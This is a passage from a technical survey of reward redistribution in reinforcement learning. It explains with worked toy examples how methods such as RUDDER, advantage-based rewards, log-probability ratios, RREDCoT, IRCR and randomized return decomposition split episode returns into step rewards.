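The theorem requires an exact match. In the original tree, aL returns 3 and bL returns 2. If a fitted model gives 2.4 and 2.6 instead, each error is only 0.6, but the best episode has changed. Errors below 0.5 could not have done this, since the true gap is 1. (A later section gives general bounds on the loss from inexact fits.)

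Xiao and colleagues therefore claim that the optimal policies are the same only when the regression loss is exactly zero. In practice, they also mix the learned rewards with the original score. Each step receives α times its learned reward, and the last step also receives (1 − α) times the true return. The mixture adds up to the true return if the learned rewards do; otherwise, mixing multiplies the error in each episode's return by α. With α = 0.8, the errors in the example fall from 0.6 to 0.48, and aL again has the higher total, 2.52 to 2.48.

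On one map of the video game StarCraft, the agents won most often with α at 0.5 or 0.8, and about 10% less often with the learned rewards alone. The smaller error in the returns may explain this, but the experiment does not rule out other benefits of keeping the true score.

### The learner must add up the rewards

In the original tree, under the decomposition that gives b two points immediately, an agent that considers only the next reward chooses b, while one that adds both rewards chooses a. Many learners fall between these two. A learner that multiplies the second reward by a weight β compares 3β for a with 2 for b, so it chooses a only if β is above 2/3.

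The threshold depends on the decomposition. If all the reward comes at the end, the learner compares 3β with 2β and chooses correctly for any positive β. If β = 0, a and b tie. Two strictly return-equivalent rewards can therefore lead to different choices if the learner gives later rewards less than their full weight.

### History-dependent rewards and the Bellman equation

Temporal-difference methods such as Q-learning don't add up whole episodes. They rely on the Bellman equation,

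Q(s, a) = E[r + γV(s′)],

in which V(s′) stands for all rewards after the next state s′. This works if the expected future reward depends only on s′. A redistribution can break this assumption while keeping every sum correct.

For example, let a and b both lead to M, with the original returns of 3, 1, 2 and 0. A redistribution again gives b two points at once, so the second reward depends on the first action:

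| First action | First reward | Second reward for L | Second reward for R | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 or 1 |
| b | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 or 0 |

A learner whose state is just M cannot tell the two histories apart, so it averages over them. If a fraction p of its episodes began with a, it estimates Q(M, L) = 3p and Q(M, R) = 3p − 2. It therefore prefers L, and V(M) = 3p. With γ = 1, it then calculates Q(start, a) = 3p and Q(start, b) = 2 + 3p. So b looks better by 2 for every p, although the best return is 3 after a and 2 after b. A Monte Carlo learner that takes L after either action adds up the rewards it receives, gets 3 for a and 2 for b, and chooses a.

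Han, Ren and colleagues call this fixed-point bias in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (2021). They construct a task in which the bias misleads a learner whose policy is already optimal. The same happens in the example if nearly all episodes begin with a. The estimates are then close to 3 for a and 5 for b, so the learner abandons the better action. They also identify an off-policy bias, which affects learners that reuse episodes from older policies. In the example, p would then reflect a mixture of old policies instead of the current one.

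The remedy is to give the learner the missing history. Splitting M back into A and B yields the correct values of 3 and 2 at the start. Han and colleagues use a Q-function whose input includes every step since the last reward signal. They prove that the correct Q-values are the only fixed point of its updates. They also prove that each updated policy is at least as good as the last, provided that the ranking of possible continuations does not depend on what came before. The merged hard case does not meet this condition, because L is better than R after a but equally good after b. Gaon and Brafman learn an automaton, a simple machine that keeps track of the relevant history, and combine it with standard algorithms. They prove that some of these combinations converge to an optimal policy.

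An end-of-episode score can depend on history. If it is the sum of earlier rewards, the final reward is Markov only if the state includes the running total, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues add it. Their preferred redistribution, which makes all expected future rewards zero, is also non-Markov in general.

Q-learning can converge to the optimal Q-values even when the next reward depends on history, if every history that leads to a given state has the same optimal Q-values there. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows this convergence on an example with non-Markov rewards. The condition fails in the example with M, where the Q-value of L is 3 after a and 0 after b.

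For a language model whose state is the whole text so far, a token reward that depends only on that text is Markov. But some methods assign credit using the finished answer, so a token's reward also depends on what the model wrote later. The expected reward for the same token can then change with the policy. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution *causal* if each step's expected reward depends only on the episode up to that step.

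Even when the best policy stays the same, learning it can become harder. Wang and colleagues trained agents to name the interval that contains the current observation, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Delaying the rewards does not change the best policy in this task, but the trained agents scored lower as the delay grew. On a pole-balancing task, scores did not decline steadily with longer delays.

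### Rewards that share only the best policies

A learner that needs only the best policy can tolerate much larger changes than return equivalence allows. Skalse and colleagues describe exactly which changes to a Markov reward keep the set of optimal policies the same. They call R₂ an *optimality-preserving transformation* of R₁ if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

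for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. Ψ is the optimal value function for the new reward. The condition means that every previously optimal action achieves that value and every other action falls short. Their Theorem 3.2 states that the set of optimal policies determines the reward up to these transformations and no further.

For example, the optimal policy in the original tree stays the same if the returns of aL, aR, bL and bR change from 3, 1, 2 and 0 to 10, 9, 1 and 0, all paid at the end. With Ψ(start) = 10, Ψ(A) = 10 and Ψ(B) = 1, equality holds for a at the start and for L in both A and B, and the other actions give lower values.

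Knowing the exact returns left two numbers free in this tree. Knowing only the optimal policy lets all six step rewards vary within limits, since small changes don't make another action optimal. It also barely constrains the size of the rewards, because multiplying them all by 1,000 preserves the optimal policies but not the returns.

The extra freedom matters if learning stops before it reaches the best policy. Under the new returns, aR scores 9 out of a possible 10 and looks nearly as good as aL, but its true return is 1, lower than bL's 2. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical algorithms may not find a global optimum, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies. Return equivalence preserves that ranking, but an optimality-preserving transformation may not.

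### An ordering condition for step rewards

Step rewards for language-model agents often come from a separate judge or checking program and don't add up to the final score. They can still lead to the best outcomes, and Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) give a necessary and sufficient condition for this in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*

For each history h and action a, let Q_step(h, a) be the highest expected sum of step rewards, possibly discounted, that the agent can collect from that point on. Let Q_out(h, a) be the highest expected final score it can still reach. Proposition 5.1 states that every policy that is optimal for the step rewards is also optimal for the outcome if and only if, at every history considered,

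the actions that maximise Q_step ⊆ the actions that maximise Q_out.

If, at every history, every action that maximises Q_step also maximises Q_out, then a policy that is optimal for the step rewards can choose only outcome-optimal actions. If some action at some history maximises Q_step but not Q_out, an optimal policy for the step rewards may choose it.

The condition allows step rewards to make some of the best actions suboptimal, as long as they never make a worse action optimal. Theorem 3.2 of Skalse and colleagues is stricter and requires the two sets of optimal actions to be identical. Ties can violate the ordering condition. For example, in the decomposition that gives b two points at once, a weight of β = 2/3 makes a and b equally good, so the learner may choose b.

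Wu and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient test. Suppose every suboptimal action has a Q_out at least g below the best. If Q_step and Q_out differ by less than g/2 everywhere, Q_step also ranks the outcome-optimal actions above the suboptimal ones. The test isn't necessary, because potential shaping can change the Q-values by any amount while preserving their order within each history. Even a carefully designed score can get this ranking wrong if it ignores relevant history. If each action has the same Q_step in two histories, but the histories have no outcome-optimal action in common, the step rewards must misrank actions in at least one of them.

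They tested the condition in a simulated task in which an agent pays for noisy readings from tools before guessing a hidden answer. The task is small enough to compute the optimal policy exactly. Models trained on the final score behaved most like this optimal policy. Models trained only on each reading's immediate progress behaved most like a short-sighted rule that chooses the reading with the largest expected immediate benefit. Models trained on step rewards built by potential shaping also stayed close to the optimal policy.

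Another experiment kept the step scores fixed and varied only the weight on later progress, much like β in the tree. With a weight of 0, the best actions were those of the short-sighted rule, and with a weight of 1 they were those of the optimal policy. The trained models switched from resembling the short-sighted rule to resembling the optimal policy between 0.5 and 0.7. On the test histories, the last violations of the ordering condition disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95, and raising the weight further made little difference to behaviour or returns.

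A small pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, showed the same contrast between training on final scores and training on immediate progress when given the task in ordinary language. All these experiments used hand-written step scores and a fixed list of actions. They don't establish how often a learned judge's scores satisfy the condition. Checking the condition directly requires Q_out, which is rarely available outside small tasks.

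## Choosing by expected future return

Exact decompositions all keep the same best policies, but some are much easier to learn from than others. Putting the whole return on the last step is exact but leaves the delay unchanged. The RUDDER method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues aims to remove the delay by giving each step the full change it makes in the expected return, so that the expected sum of later rewards is zero. Two other common choices, advantages and log-probability ratios, follow nearly the same rule. All three depend on a policy, because the expected return after a step depends on what the agent does next.

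### Differences of Q-values

Arjona-Medina and colleagues start from a task that pays its whole return at the last step, without discounting. The Q-value of any step in such a task is the expected return of the whole episode, since the agent has not received anything yet. They call a redistribution *optimal* if, after every step, the expected sum of all later rewards is zero. The new reward may depend on the current state and action and on the previous ones. Their Theorem 2 states that such a redistribution is optimal exactly when the expected reward for each step is

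Qπ(sₜ, aₜ) − Qπ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

where the Q-values are those of the original task. The first step has no predecessor and receives its whole Q-value.

In the original tree, the action sequences aL, aR, bL and bR return 3, 1, 2 and 0, respectively. If the agent chooses at random, the expected return after a is 2, so a receives a reward of 2. Choosing L then raises the expected return to 3 and receives 1, while choosing R lowers it to 1 and receives −1. If the agent always plays L, the expected return after a is already 3, so a receives 3, L receives 0 and R receives −2.

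| Step reward | Random policy | Policy that always plays L |
|---|---|---|
| r(start, a) | 2 | 3 |
| r(start, b) | 1 | 2 |
| r(A, L) | 1 | 0 |
| r(A, R) | −1 | −2 |
| r(B, L) | 1 | 0 |
| r(B, R) | −1 | −2 |

Both columns reproduce the four returns, and in each the expected reward after the first step is zero under that column's policy. The tree's free numbers are c = 2 and d = 1 for the random policy, and c = 3 and d = 2 for the other policy.

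The criterion selects one exact decomposition for its usefulness in learning. Neither column estimates a hidden true reward. The Q-value differences depend only on the returns and the policy, so they would be the same whichever exact decomposition the environment used.

The proof of Theorem 2 starts from the fact that the redistribution keeps every return, so the expected return after step t equals the rewards assigned so far plus the expected later rewards. If the expected later rewards are zero, the rewards assigned up to step t add up to Qπ(sₜ, aₜ), and those assigned up to step t − 1 add up to Qπ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). The reward for step t is therefore the difference between these Q-values. For the converse, the original task gives no reward before the end, so the Q-value of a step is the average Q-value of the next step. If each reward is the difference between consecutive Q-values, every later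 reward is then zero on average.

### When chance intervenes

The reward also has to depend on the previous step because transitions can be random. Suppose that action a always leads to state M, while b leads to M or Z with equal probability. In M, action L returns 3 and R returns 1. In Z, every action returns 0. For a random policy, the expected return is 2 after a and 1 after b. An agent that takes L in M then receives 3 − 2 = 1 if it reached M through a, but 3 − 1 = 2 if it reached M through b. The reward is larger after b because the Q-value of b averages over M and Z, so it could not include the luck of landing in M.

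The reward for L therefore varies with the route, but this does not affect the comparison between L and R. The average redistributed reward for an action equals its original Q-value minus an offset that depends only on the state (Arjona-Medina and colleagues, Theorem 3). A random policy reaches M twice as often by a as by b, so the average reward in M is 4/3 for L and −2/3 for R. The gap is 2, as it was between the original returns of 3 and 1. Advantages are also unchanged. An agent can therefore compare actions by averaging their immediate rewards, without propagating anything back from the end of the episode.

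Collecting the data with a different policy changes the offset but not the gap, as long as the Q-values in the formula are still those of π.

### Why the rewards must change with the policy

The comparison ranks actions correctly for an agent that goes on to follow π, but π may not be the best policy. In the hard case, where aL, aR, bL and bR return 3, −5, 2 and 2, a random policy has an expected return of −1 after a and 2 after b. The redistribution assigns these values to a and b. Action b is the better first action for an agent that will then choose at random between L and R, but the best episode is aL, which begins with a.

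In state A, L receives 4 and R receives −4. An agent trained on these rewards will learn to choose L there, which raises the expected return after a to 3. A new redistribution would then favour a. But if the agent stops choosing a before it has learned to choose L in A, it may settle on b. Arjona-Medina and colleagues update the redistribution during learning, and warn that convergence to an optimal policy is hard to prove because learning can settle at a stable point that isn't optimal.

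### How RUDDER estimates the differences

In practice the Q-values are unknown, so RUDDER trains an LSTM to predict the final return after every step. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence in order and keeps a memory of it. The reward for a step is the change in the LSTM's prediction.

*Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher et al., 2022) illustrates this with an agent that must take a key and unlock a door to receive a treasure at the end. The expected return jumps when the agent takes the key and again when it opens the door, and stays constant in between. A network that finds the largest jumps removes most of its prediction error, so even rough predictions can assign reward to the right steps.

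The changes in prediction add up to the last prediction, which may differ from the actual return. RUDDER adds the difference as an extra reward at the end. If the network predicts 1.2 after a and 2.6 after aL, and the actual return is 3, the rewards are 1.2, 1.4 and a correction of 0.4.

If the last state contains the running score, the network can predict the return from that state alone, and the reward would then stay at the end of the episode. To prevent this, RUDDER feeds the network the differences between consecutive steps instead of the states themselves. For video games, it uses the pixel changes between two frames, along with the current frame.

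Differences between consecutive predictions would be simpler to compute with an ordinary Q-network, but it predicts from each state separately, so its errors vary from step to step and create false rewards where nothing important happened. An LSTM carries its memory forward, so the errors in consecutive predictions tend to be similar and largely cancel when subtracted.

### What RUDDER achieved

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on three small tasks they designed to expose weaknesses of existing methods. In one, the agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two affect the return. The right pair of moves loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns 50 immediately. In another, the agent can defuse a bomb, which earns 1,000 points at the end half the time, or collect small rewards by running away. On all three tasks, RUDDER needed fewer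 episodes than every competing method to reach 90% of the maximum expected return. Its lead over temporal-difference learning grew exponentially with the delay.

They also added RUDDER to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and trained it on 52 Atari games. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and plain PPO on 20. RUDDER's final score was higher on 29 games, little more than half, and lower on 23. Both versions used the same exploration strategy, so the comparison isolates the effect of redistributing the reward. The clearest gains came on Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest, which were chosen for their long delays. In Bowling, RUDDER moved the reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball into the pins. Its developers caution that it may not help when rewards arrive promptly, because the LSTM takes extra time to train and can introduce spurious rewards.

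An LSTM also needs many episodes, including successful ones. Patil and colleagues replaced it with a technique biologists use to align related protein sequences. Their method aligns a few successful demonstrations and scores how well a new episode matches them so far. Each step receives the change in this score, and a correction at the end again preserves the return. They tested both methods on a task where the agent must collect a key and open a chest, with two, five or ten training episodes. The alignment method gave these events above-average reward 96% of the time, compared with 46% for the LSTM. However, its scores measure similarity to the demonstrations, so a good strategy that nobody demonstrated would receive little reward before the end.

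### Advantages as step rewards

An advantage is also a change in expected return, but it starts from the value of the current state instead of the Q-value of the previous step. If all reward comes at the end, a Q-value difference splits into two parts:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) = [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] + [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)].

The first bracket is the advantage of the current action. The second is the luck of the last transition, which averages to zero and is not included in advantages.

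Jia and colleagues proved that the advantages of any policy μ can serve as step rewards. If an agent follows π and collects μ's advantages, its expected total is

J(π) − J(μ),

where J is the expected return. J(μ) is the same number whatever π is, so the ranking of policies and the gaps between them don't change. This holds even if μ is a bad policy. The reason is that an advantage equals, on average, the step's reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one, so the intermediate values cancel as they do in potential shaping.

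Advantages therefore do not quite decompose the return. Their sum is lower than the return by the starting value, and when outcomes depend on chance, the sum in a single episode can differ further. In the example with M and Z, a random policy has a starting value of 1.5. An agent that plays b, lands in M and plays L collects advantages of −0.5 and 1, a total of 0.5, but its return minus the starting value is 1.5. The difference of 1 is again the luck of reaching M. An agent that lands in Z is unlucky by the same amount, so the sum of advantages and the return minus the starting value agree on average.

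Estimated advantages are enough if they are accurate. The proof of Theorem 6 in Jia and colleagues shows that if the estimate has mean squared error ε and a policy comes within δ of the highest total of estimated rewards, that policy's true expected return is at most 2H√(Cε) + δ below the optimum. H is the number of steps, and C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often some policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data contain it. One way to obtain the estimates is to restart the task from the middle of an episode, let μ finish it many times and average the outcomes, which requires more than a fixed set of episode returns.

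### Why raw Q-values fail

Some methods for training language models use Q-values themselves as step rewards. This can change the best policy, because each Q-value already includes the rewards expected later. Adding the Q-values of successive steps counts those rewards again.

The hard case shows the problem. The following table gives three kinds of step reward, all computed for a random policy:

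| | Difference of Q-values | Advantage | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a at the start | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| b at the start | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| L in A | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| R in A | −4 | −4 | −5 |
| L or R in B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum for aL | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Sum for bL or bR | 2 | 1.5 | 4 |

Summed advantages are higher for aL, at 2.5 against 1.5 for b, and this gap equals the gap between the true returns. Summed Q-values are higher for b, at 4 against 2 for aL. After b, the agent is certain to get 2 points, and the Q-values include those points at both steps.

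Jia and colleagues prove in Theorem 7 that the loss can be at least a third of the largest possible return. Their example uses the same tree, with returns of 1, 0, 2/3 and 1/2 for aL, aR, bL and bR, and μ plays a and then R. Under μ, the Q-value of a is 0 and the Q-value of b is 1/2. The Q-values along each path sum to 1 for aL and 7/6 for bL, so the agent chooses bL and gets a return of 2/3 instead of 1. With μ's advantages, the sums are 1 for aL and 2/3 for bL, so the agent correctly chooses aL.

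The mistake is adding up the Q-values. An agent that instead picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state does at least as well as μ, though it may still miss the best policy, as it does in the hard case.

### Log-probability ratios

Two versions of a language model can also provide step rewards, without a separate reward model. Developers often train a model with reinforcement learning under a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, such as the version they started from. The training maximises the expected sum of

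r(sₜ, aₜ) − β log[π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)],

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Let π* be the best policy for this objective and V*(s) the highest penalised return that the model can expect from state s. In each state, π* chooses action a with probability

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp{(r(s, a) + E[V*(s′)] − V*(s)) / β}.

Taking logarithms gives

β log[π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + E[V*(s′)] − V*(s).

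If each action has only one possible result, as when a model adds a token to a text, the expectation is V*(s′). The right-hand side is then the true reward plus an undiscounted potential-shaping term with potential V*. The intermediate values cancel over an episode, so the log-ratios, multiplied by β, sum to the return minus V*(start). Two answers to the same question have the same start, so the difference between their sums equals the difference between their returns.

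In the hard case, suppose the reference policy chooses at random and β = 1. The best penalised policy plays a with probability 0.576 and then L with probability 0.9997. The log-ratios are log(0.576/0.5) = 0.14 and log(0.9997/0.5) = 0.69, which total 0.83. For b they are −0.17 and 0. The totals differ by 1, as they should. Here a also has the higher reward on the first step, because the trained policy almost never plays R in A.

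This choice also depends on the policy and on β. With a very large β, the trained policy stays close to the reference policy, and β times the log-ratio approaches the advantage under the reference policy, which is −1.5 for a and 1.5 for b. With β close to zero, the product approaches the advantage under the best policy, which is 0 for a and −1 for b. So a positive log-ratio on one token does not mean that training rewarded that token, because training may have given no reward until the final answer.

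### Log-ratios when the environment is random

The cancellation fails when an action can have several results, as when an agent calls a search tool and can't predict the reply. The log-ratio for the call contains the average of V* over the possible replies, but the next log-ratio subtracts V* for the reply that came. These two terms don't cancel, and V* can't be determined from the two models' probabilities. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the log-ratios no longer recover the reward.

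They show, however, that β times the log-ratio, which they call the *progress advantage*, is still exactly the advantage in the penalised task, whether or not the task involves chance. Its sum over an episode omits luck, like the advantages in the example with M and Z. Luck averages out over episodes, so every policy's expected total is still its expected return minus V*(start). The progress advantage is therefore sound as a training reward, but it can give a misleading score to a single episode that succeeded or failed by chance.

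Oh and colleagues used it to judge single episodes. They had agents attempt each task eight times and picked the attempt with the best score. Across four benchmarks of tool use and customer service, this raised the average success rate from 33.1% to 38.8% for the model Gemma4-4B, and from 54.7% to 62.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. The best competing scorers reached 33.6% and 55.8%. The improvement came mainly from an online shopping benchmark and an airline customer-service benchmark. On the other two, the selected attempts did no better than a single attempt in which the model always chose the most likely token.

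These experiments depart from the theory in two ways. Developers rarely release the reference model, so Oh and colleagues mostly used a public base model instead. They also took the average, minimum or maximum of the token scores, whichever worked best for each task, rather than summing them to get the return. Their method still beat the other scorers when they used one fixed rule for every task.

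A smaller experiment with a known reference comes closer to the theory. They trained a model on two puzzle games, generated 128 attempts at each of 64 new puzzles and again picked the best-scoring attempt. In Sokoban, where the result of every move is certain, the best-scoring attempt succeeded on every puzzle. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, choosing by score did better than random selection but was far from perfect. This is what one would expect from a score that leaves out luck. In Sokoban, replacing the true reference with a base model reduced the improvement over random selection to 4.1 percentage points.

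### Estimating the change for chains of thought

When a language model reasons without tools, adding a token to the text has only one possible result, so the token's Q-value is the value of the resulting text. If the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, this value is the probability that the model will answer correctly. Each token after the first should therefore receive the change it makes in that probability, whether the method uses Q-value differences or advantages. The two differ only on the first token, where the Q-value difference also includes the starting probability.

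The direct way to measure the probability is to let the model finish the text many times from each point. Ielanskyi and colleagues did this for 500 mathematics problems, with 20 completions at each of up to 40 points per solution, which took about 80 GPU-hours. Researchers have therefore looked for estimates that need less computation.

*OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) updates the probability of success by Bayes' rule. Suppose that probability is 0.5, and the next token is three times as likely in a successful continuation as in a failed one. The probability rises to 0.75, and the token receives the increase of 0.25. If the probability were already 0.99, the same token would receive less than 0.01. The method estimates the ratio by comparing the token's probability with and without the correct answer in the prompt. But without the answer, the model's probability mixes successful and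 failed continuations, so the estimated ratio is too close to 1. In the first example, it would be 1.5 instead of 3, and the token would receive 0.1 instead of 0.25.

The exact changes add up to the score minus the starting probability, but the credits used in training don't, because the method limits extreme evidence and gives every token's credit the same sign as the outcome of the whole answer. The method still improved on GRPO and two other methods by up to 6.0 percentage points on AMC'23, a mathematics competition, and up to 5.2 on AIME'24.

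### RREDCoT

RREDCoT, the method of Ielanskyi and colleagues, applies RUDDER's rule to segments of reasoning instead of single tokens. It first splits the text at markers such as line breaks. It then repeatedly merges the neighbouring segments in which the model was least uncertain about its next tokens, until the desired number of segments remains. The reward for a segment is the sum of two changes:

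- the change in the probability that the model would give the reference answer if it stopped reasoning at that point;
- the change in the probability that it would write out a reference solution, which stands in for the value of continuing to reason.

The model evaluates existing text without generating more. Scoring the solutions from the 80-hour experiment took about 0.3 GPU-hours. The scores correlated fairly well with the compute-intensive estimates, especially towards the end of a solution.

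The second change is the weaker estimate, which counts only the reference solutions and so underestimates the chance of success. If a problem has several very different solutions, a segment that makes progress toward one not among the references may even lower the estimate. Ielanskyi and colleagues expect this to be rare in mathematics. The method can't be used as it stands on problems without an informative reference solution.

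They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 500 steps, with answers of up to 25,000 tokens, and compared the result with GRPO. The scores are the share of correct answers:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.692 | 0.429 | 0.267 | 0.906 | 0.781 |
| GRPO | 0.850 | 0.600 | 0.442 | 0.915 | 0.804 |
| RREDCoT | 0.908 | 0.583 | 0.475 | 0.935 | 0.823 |

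RREDCoT scored higher on four of the five tests, but by modest margins. The largest gap, on AIME 2024, amounts to 14 answers out of 240, because the test has only 30 questions and each was attempted eight times. RREDCoT also used 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as training without redistribution, and it learned from reference solutions, while GRPO needed only a check of the final answer.

The normalisation also weakens the connection to RUDDER. In this experiment, RREDCoT divided the segment scores by the sum of their absolute values, which gives weights that add up to 1 only if no score is negative. For example, raw scores of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.2 give weights that add up to 0.6, so an answer with a negative-scoring segment loses part of its return. In a second experiment, on a smaller model, the method used a softmax, which makes every weight positive and the total 1. This preserves the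 return, but a segment that made the correct answer less likely still receives part of the reward when the result is correct, whereas a Q-value difference would penalise it.

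## Choosing by regression and penalties

RUDDER has to predict the final return after every step. Return regression uses only complete episodes and their returns to fit a reward r(s, a) whose sum over each episode predicts the return. Many rewards fit equally well, so the choice among them depends on something else, such as a penalty, the form of the model or the training procedure. Even in the original tree, where aL, aR, bL and bR return 3, 1, 2 and 0, common penalties select different step rewards, and some of these rewards do not reproduce the returns.

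### Least squares and the smallest rewards

The estimator of Efroni and colleagues minimises

‖G − N r‖² + λ‖r‖²,

where N is the matrix of visit counts, G is the list of returns and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a list. The first term measures how badly the step rewards predict the returns. The second is a penalty on large rewards, with a strength λ above zero. The solution is

r̂ = (NᵀN + λI)⁻¹ Nᵀ G,

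where I is the identity matrix. Adding λI makes the matrix in brackets invertible even if the episodes leave some rewards undetermined, so the formula always gives exactly one answer.

As λ shrinks to zero, that answer approaches the *minimum-norm solution*, the exact decomposition with the smallest sum of squared rewards. In the tree, setting r(start, a) = c leaves 3 − c for L and 1 − c for R in state A. The sum c² + (3 − c)² + (1 − c)² is smallest at c = 4/3, so the rewards are 4/3 for a, 5/3 for L and −1/3 for R. The same calculation after b gives 2/3 for b, 4/3 for L and −2/3 for R.

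The true step rewards affect this calculation only through the returns. The environment might give all the reward at the end, one point immediately for *a*, or two points immediately for *b*. All three cases produce the same incorrect estimate.

The error bound of Efroni and colleagues gives almost no information about reward errors that leave every return the same, because it never tightens for them. Its limit on the sum of their squares is never below the number of state-action pairs. Rewards are assumed to lie between 0 and 1, so the squared differences between two reward lists in that range can't add up to more than this anyway.

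If λ does not go to zero, the penalty also shrinks the sums. With λ = 1 and one run of each episode, a and L each receive 1, so the predicted return of aL is 2 instead of 3. With 100 runs of each episode, the prediction rises to 2.98.

The minimum-norm solution also depends on details that have nothing to do with the task. If state A has a second button that does exactly what R does, the penalty counts the reward for R twice, and the reward for a falls from 4/3 to 5/4. If we instead add 3 to every return, the first step receives 2 of the extra points and the second step receives 1, because two episodes share each first step and a reward there counts toward both returns.

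Training can reach the minimum-norm solution without an explicit penalty. If it starts with all step rewards at zero and follows the gradient of the squared error, each update adds a linear combination of the rows of N. The minimum-norm solution is the only exact decomposition that is a combination of these rows, so training converges to it. If training starts from another list m, it converges to the exact decomposition nearest to m. Adding a penalty λ‖r − m‖² to the squared error gives the same result as λ approaches zero. This penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on m. In both cases, the choice of m determines the part of the solution that the returns leave open.

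Prior knowledge matters most when returns are scarce. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning system for ADAPT, a planned trial of an app that suggests physical activity. The system decides twice a day, from Monday to Saturday, whether to send a suggestion, and its reward is a weekly survey score for how the participant feels about being active. One design divides each weekly reward among that week's 12 decisions, using the participant's state and later measurements such as the step count over the next four hours. In 36 weeks, a participant supplies at most 36 survey scores for 432 decisions. Liu and colleagues therefore start the Q-function from a Gaussian prior fitted to data from an earlier trial.

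### Average returns as step rewards

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, take a simpler approach. Their method, IRCR, gives each state-action pair the average return of the recorded episodes that contain it:

r(s, a) = E[G(τ) | (s, a) ∈ τ].

Basing the reward for (s, a) on the average return over its recorded occurrences assumes that every step contributed equally to the return. Ren and colleagues show that, if all episodes have T steps, these averages divided by T solve a regression that predicts the whole return from each step separately. The loss is the average of (G(τ) − T r(s, a))² over all recorded steps.

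Giving every step of one episode the reward G/T preserves that episode's return. But the reward for a state-action pair is the average of G/T over all the episodes that contain it, so the rewards along an episode generally don't sum to its return. If the tree's four episodes are equally common in the data, the rewards are 1 for a and 1.5 for L in A. They sum to 2.5, while aL returns 3. The best episode is still aL, because the rewards along bL sum to only 1.5.

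In the hard case, where the returns are 3, −5, 2 and 2, dividing the average returns by two gives rewards that sum to 1 for aL and 2 for bL or bR. An agent that maximises these rewards chooses b and gets a return of 2, although aL would have returned 3. The average returns are the Q-values of the random policy that collected the data, so their sums favour b, as the Q-value rewards did in the previous section, and halving them doesn't change the order.

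Data from a better policy would correct the mistake, but more data from the same random policy would not. Suppose a fraction p of the episodes that reach A continue with L. The average return after a is then 8p − 5, and the rewards for aL sum to 4p − 1. This sum exceeds 2 when p is above 3/4. An agent that still visits A will learn to choose L there, because L has the higher reward. As such episodes accumulate, the averages come to favour aL. Whether this happens depends on how long the agent keeps trying a and how many old episodes stay in the data.

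Gangwani and colleagues do not divide by T. This makes no difference when all episodes have the same length, but when lengths vary it can favour long episodes, as unnormalised segment scores can.

IRCR is easy to implement because it needs no reward network. According to Ren and colleagues, it had the best published results before theirs on MuJoCo tasks, in which simulated robots learn to run, hop or swim. In their experiments, the agent receives the total of the usual step rewards only at the end of an episode, which can last up to 1,000 steps.

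### Randomized return decomposition

Fitting a reward network to whole episodes of that length is expensive, because every update has to evaluate all 1,000 steps. In the randomized return decomposition (RRD) of Ren and colleagues, the network evaluates K randomly chosen steps and multiplies their sum by T/K to estimate the total. The loss is

E[(G(τ) − (T/K) Σ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))²],

where the sum runs over the sampled steps. The estimate is right on average, but its variance adds to the squared error. Ren and colleagues prove that the loss equals the ordinary regression loss plus the average over episodes of

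w T² Var(r̂), with w = (1/K)(1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)),

where Var(r̂) is the variance of the step rewards within an episode. RRD therefore selects rewards that vary little from step to step. If K = 1, then w = 1 and the solution is IRCR's averages divided by T. If K = T, then w = 0 and the penalty disappears.

For a two-step episode with rewards r₁ and r₂, the loss becomes

(G − r₁ − r₂)² + w(r₁ − r₂)².

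Only w = 0 and w = 1 are possible with two steps, but other values show how the penalty works. As w approaches zero, the fit selects the exact decomposition with the smallest variance within episodes, which differs from the minimum-norm solution. For the original tree, with equally common episodes, the selected rewards are:

| Step reward | Minimum norm | Minimum variance (w near 0) | Average return ÷ 2 (w = 1) |
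|---|---|---|---|
| r(start, a) | 4/3 | 1 | 1 |
| r(start, b) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| r(A, L) | 5/3 | 2 | 3/2 |
| r(A, R) | −1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| r(B, L) | 4/3 | 3/2 | 1 |
| r(B, R) | −2/3 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Sum for aL | 3 | 3 | 5/2 |
| Sum for bL | 2 | 2 | 3/2 |

In the hard case, the fitted rewards for aL sum to (3 − w)/(1 + w), while those for bL and bR sum to 2 for any w. So aL remains the best episode only if w is below 1/3. A weak penalty selects among decompositions that nearly match the returns, but a strong one can change which episode has the highest fitted total.

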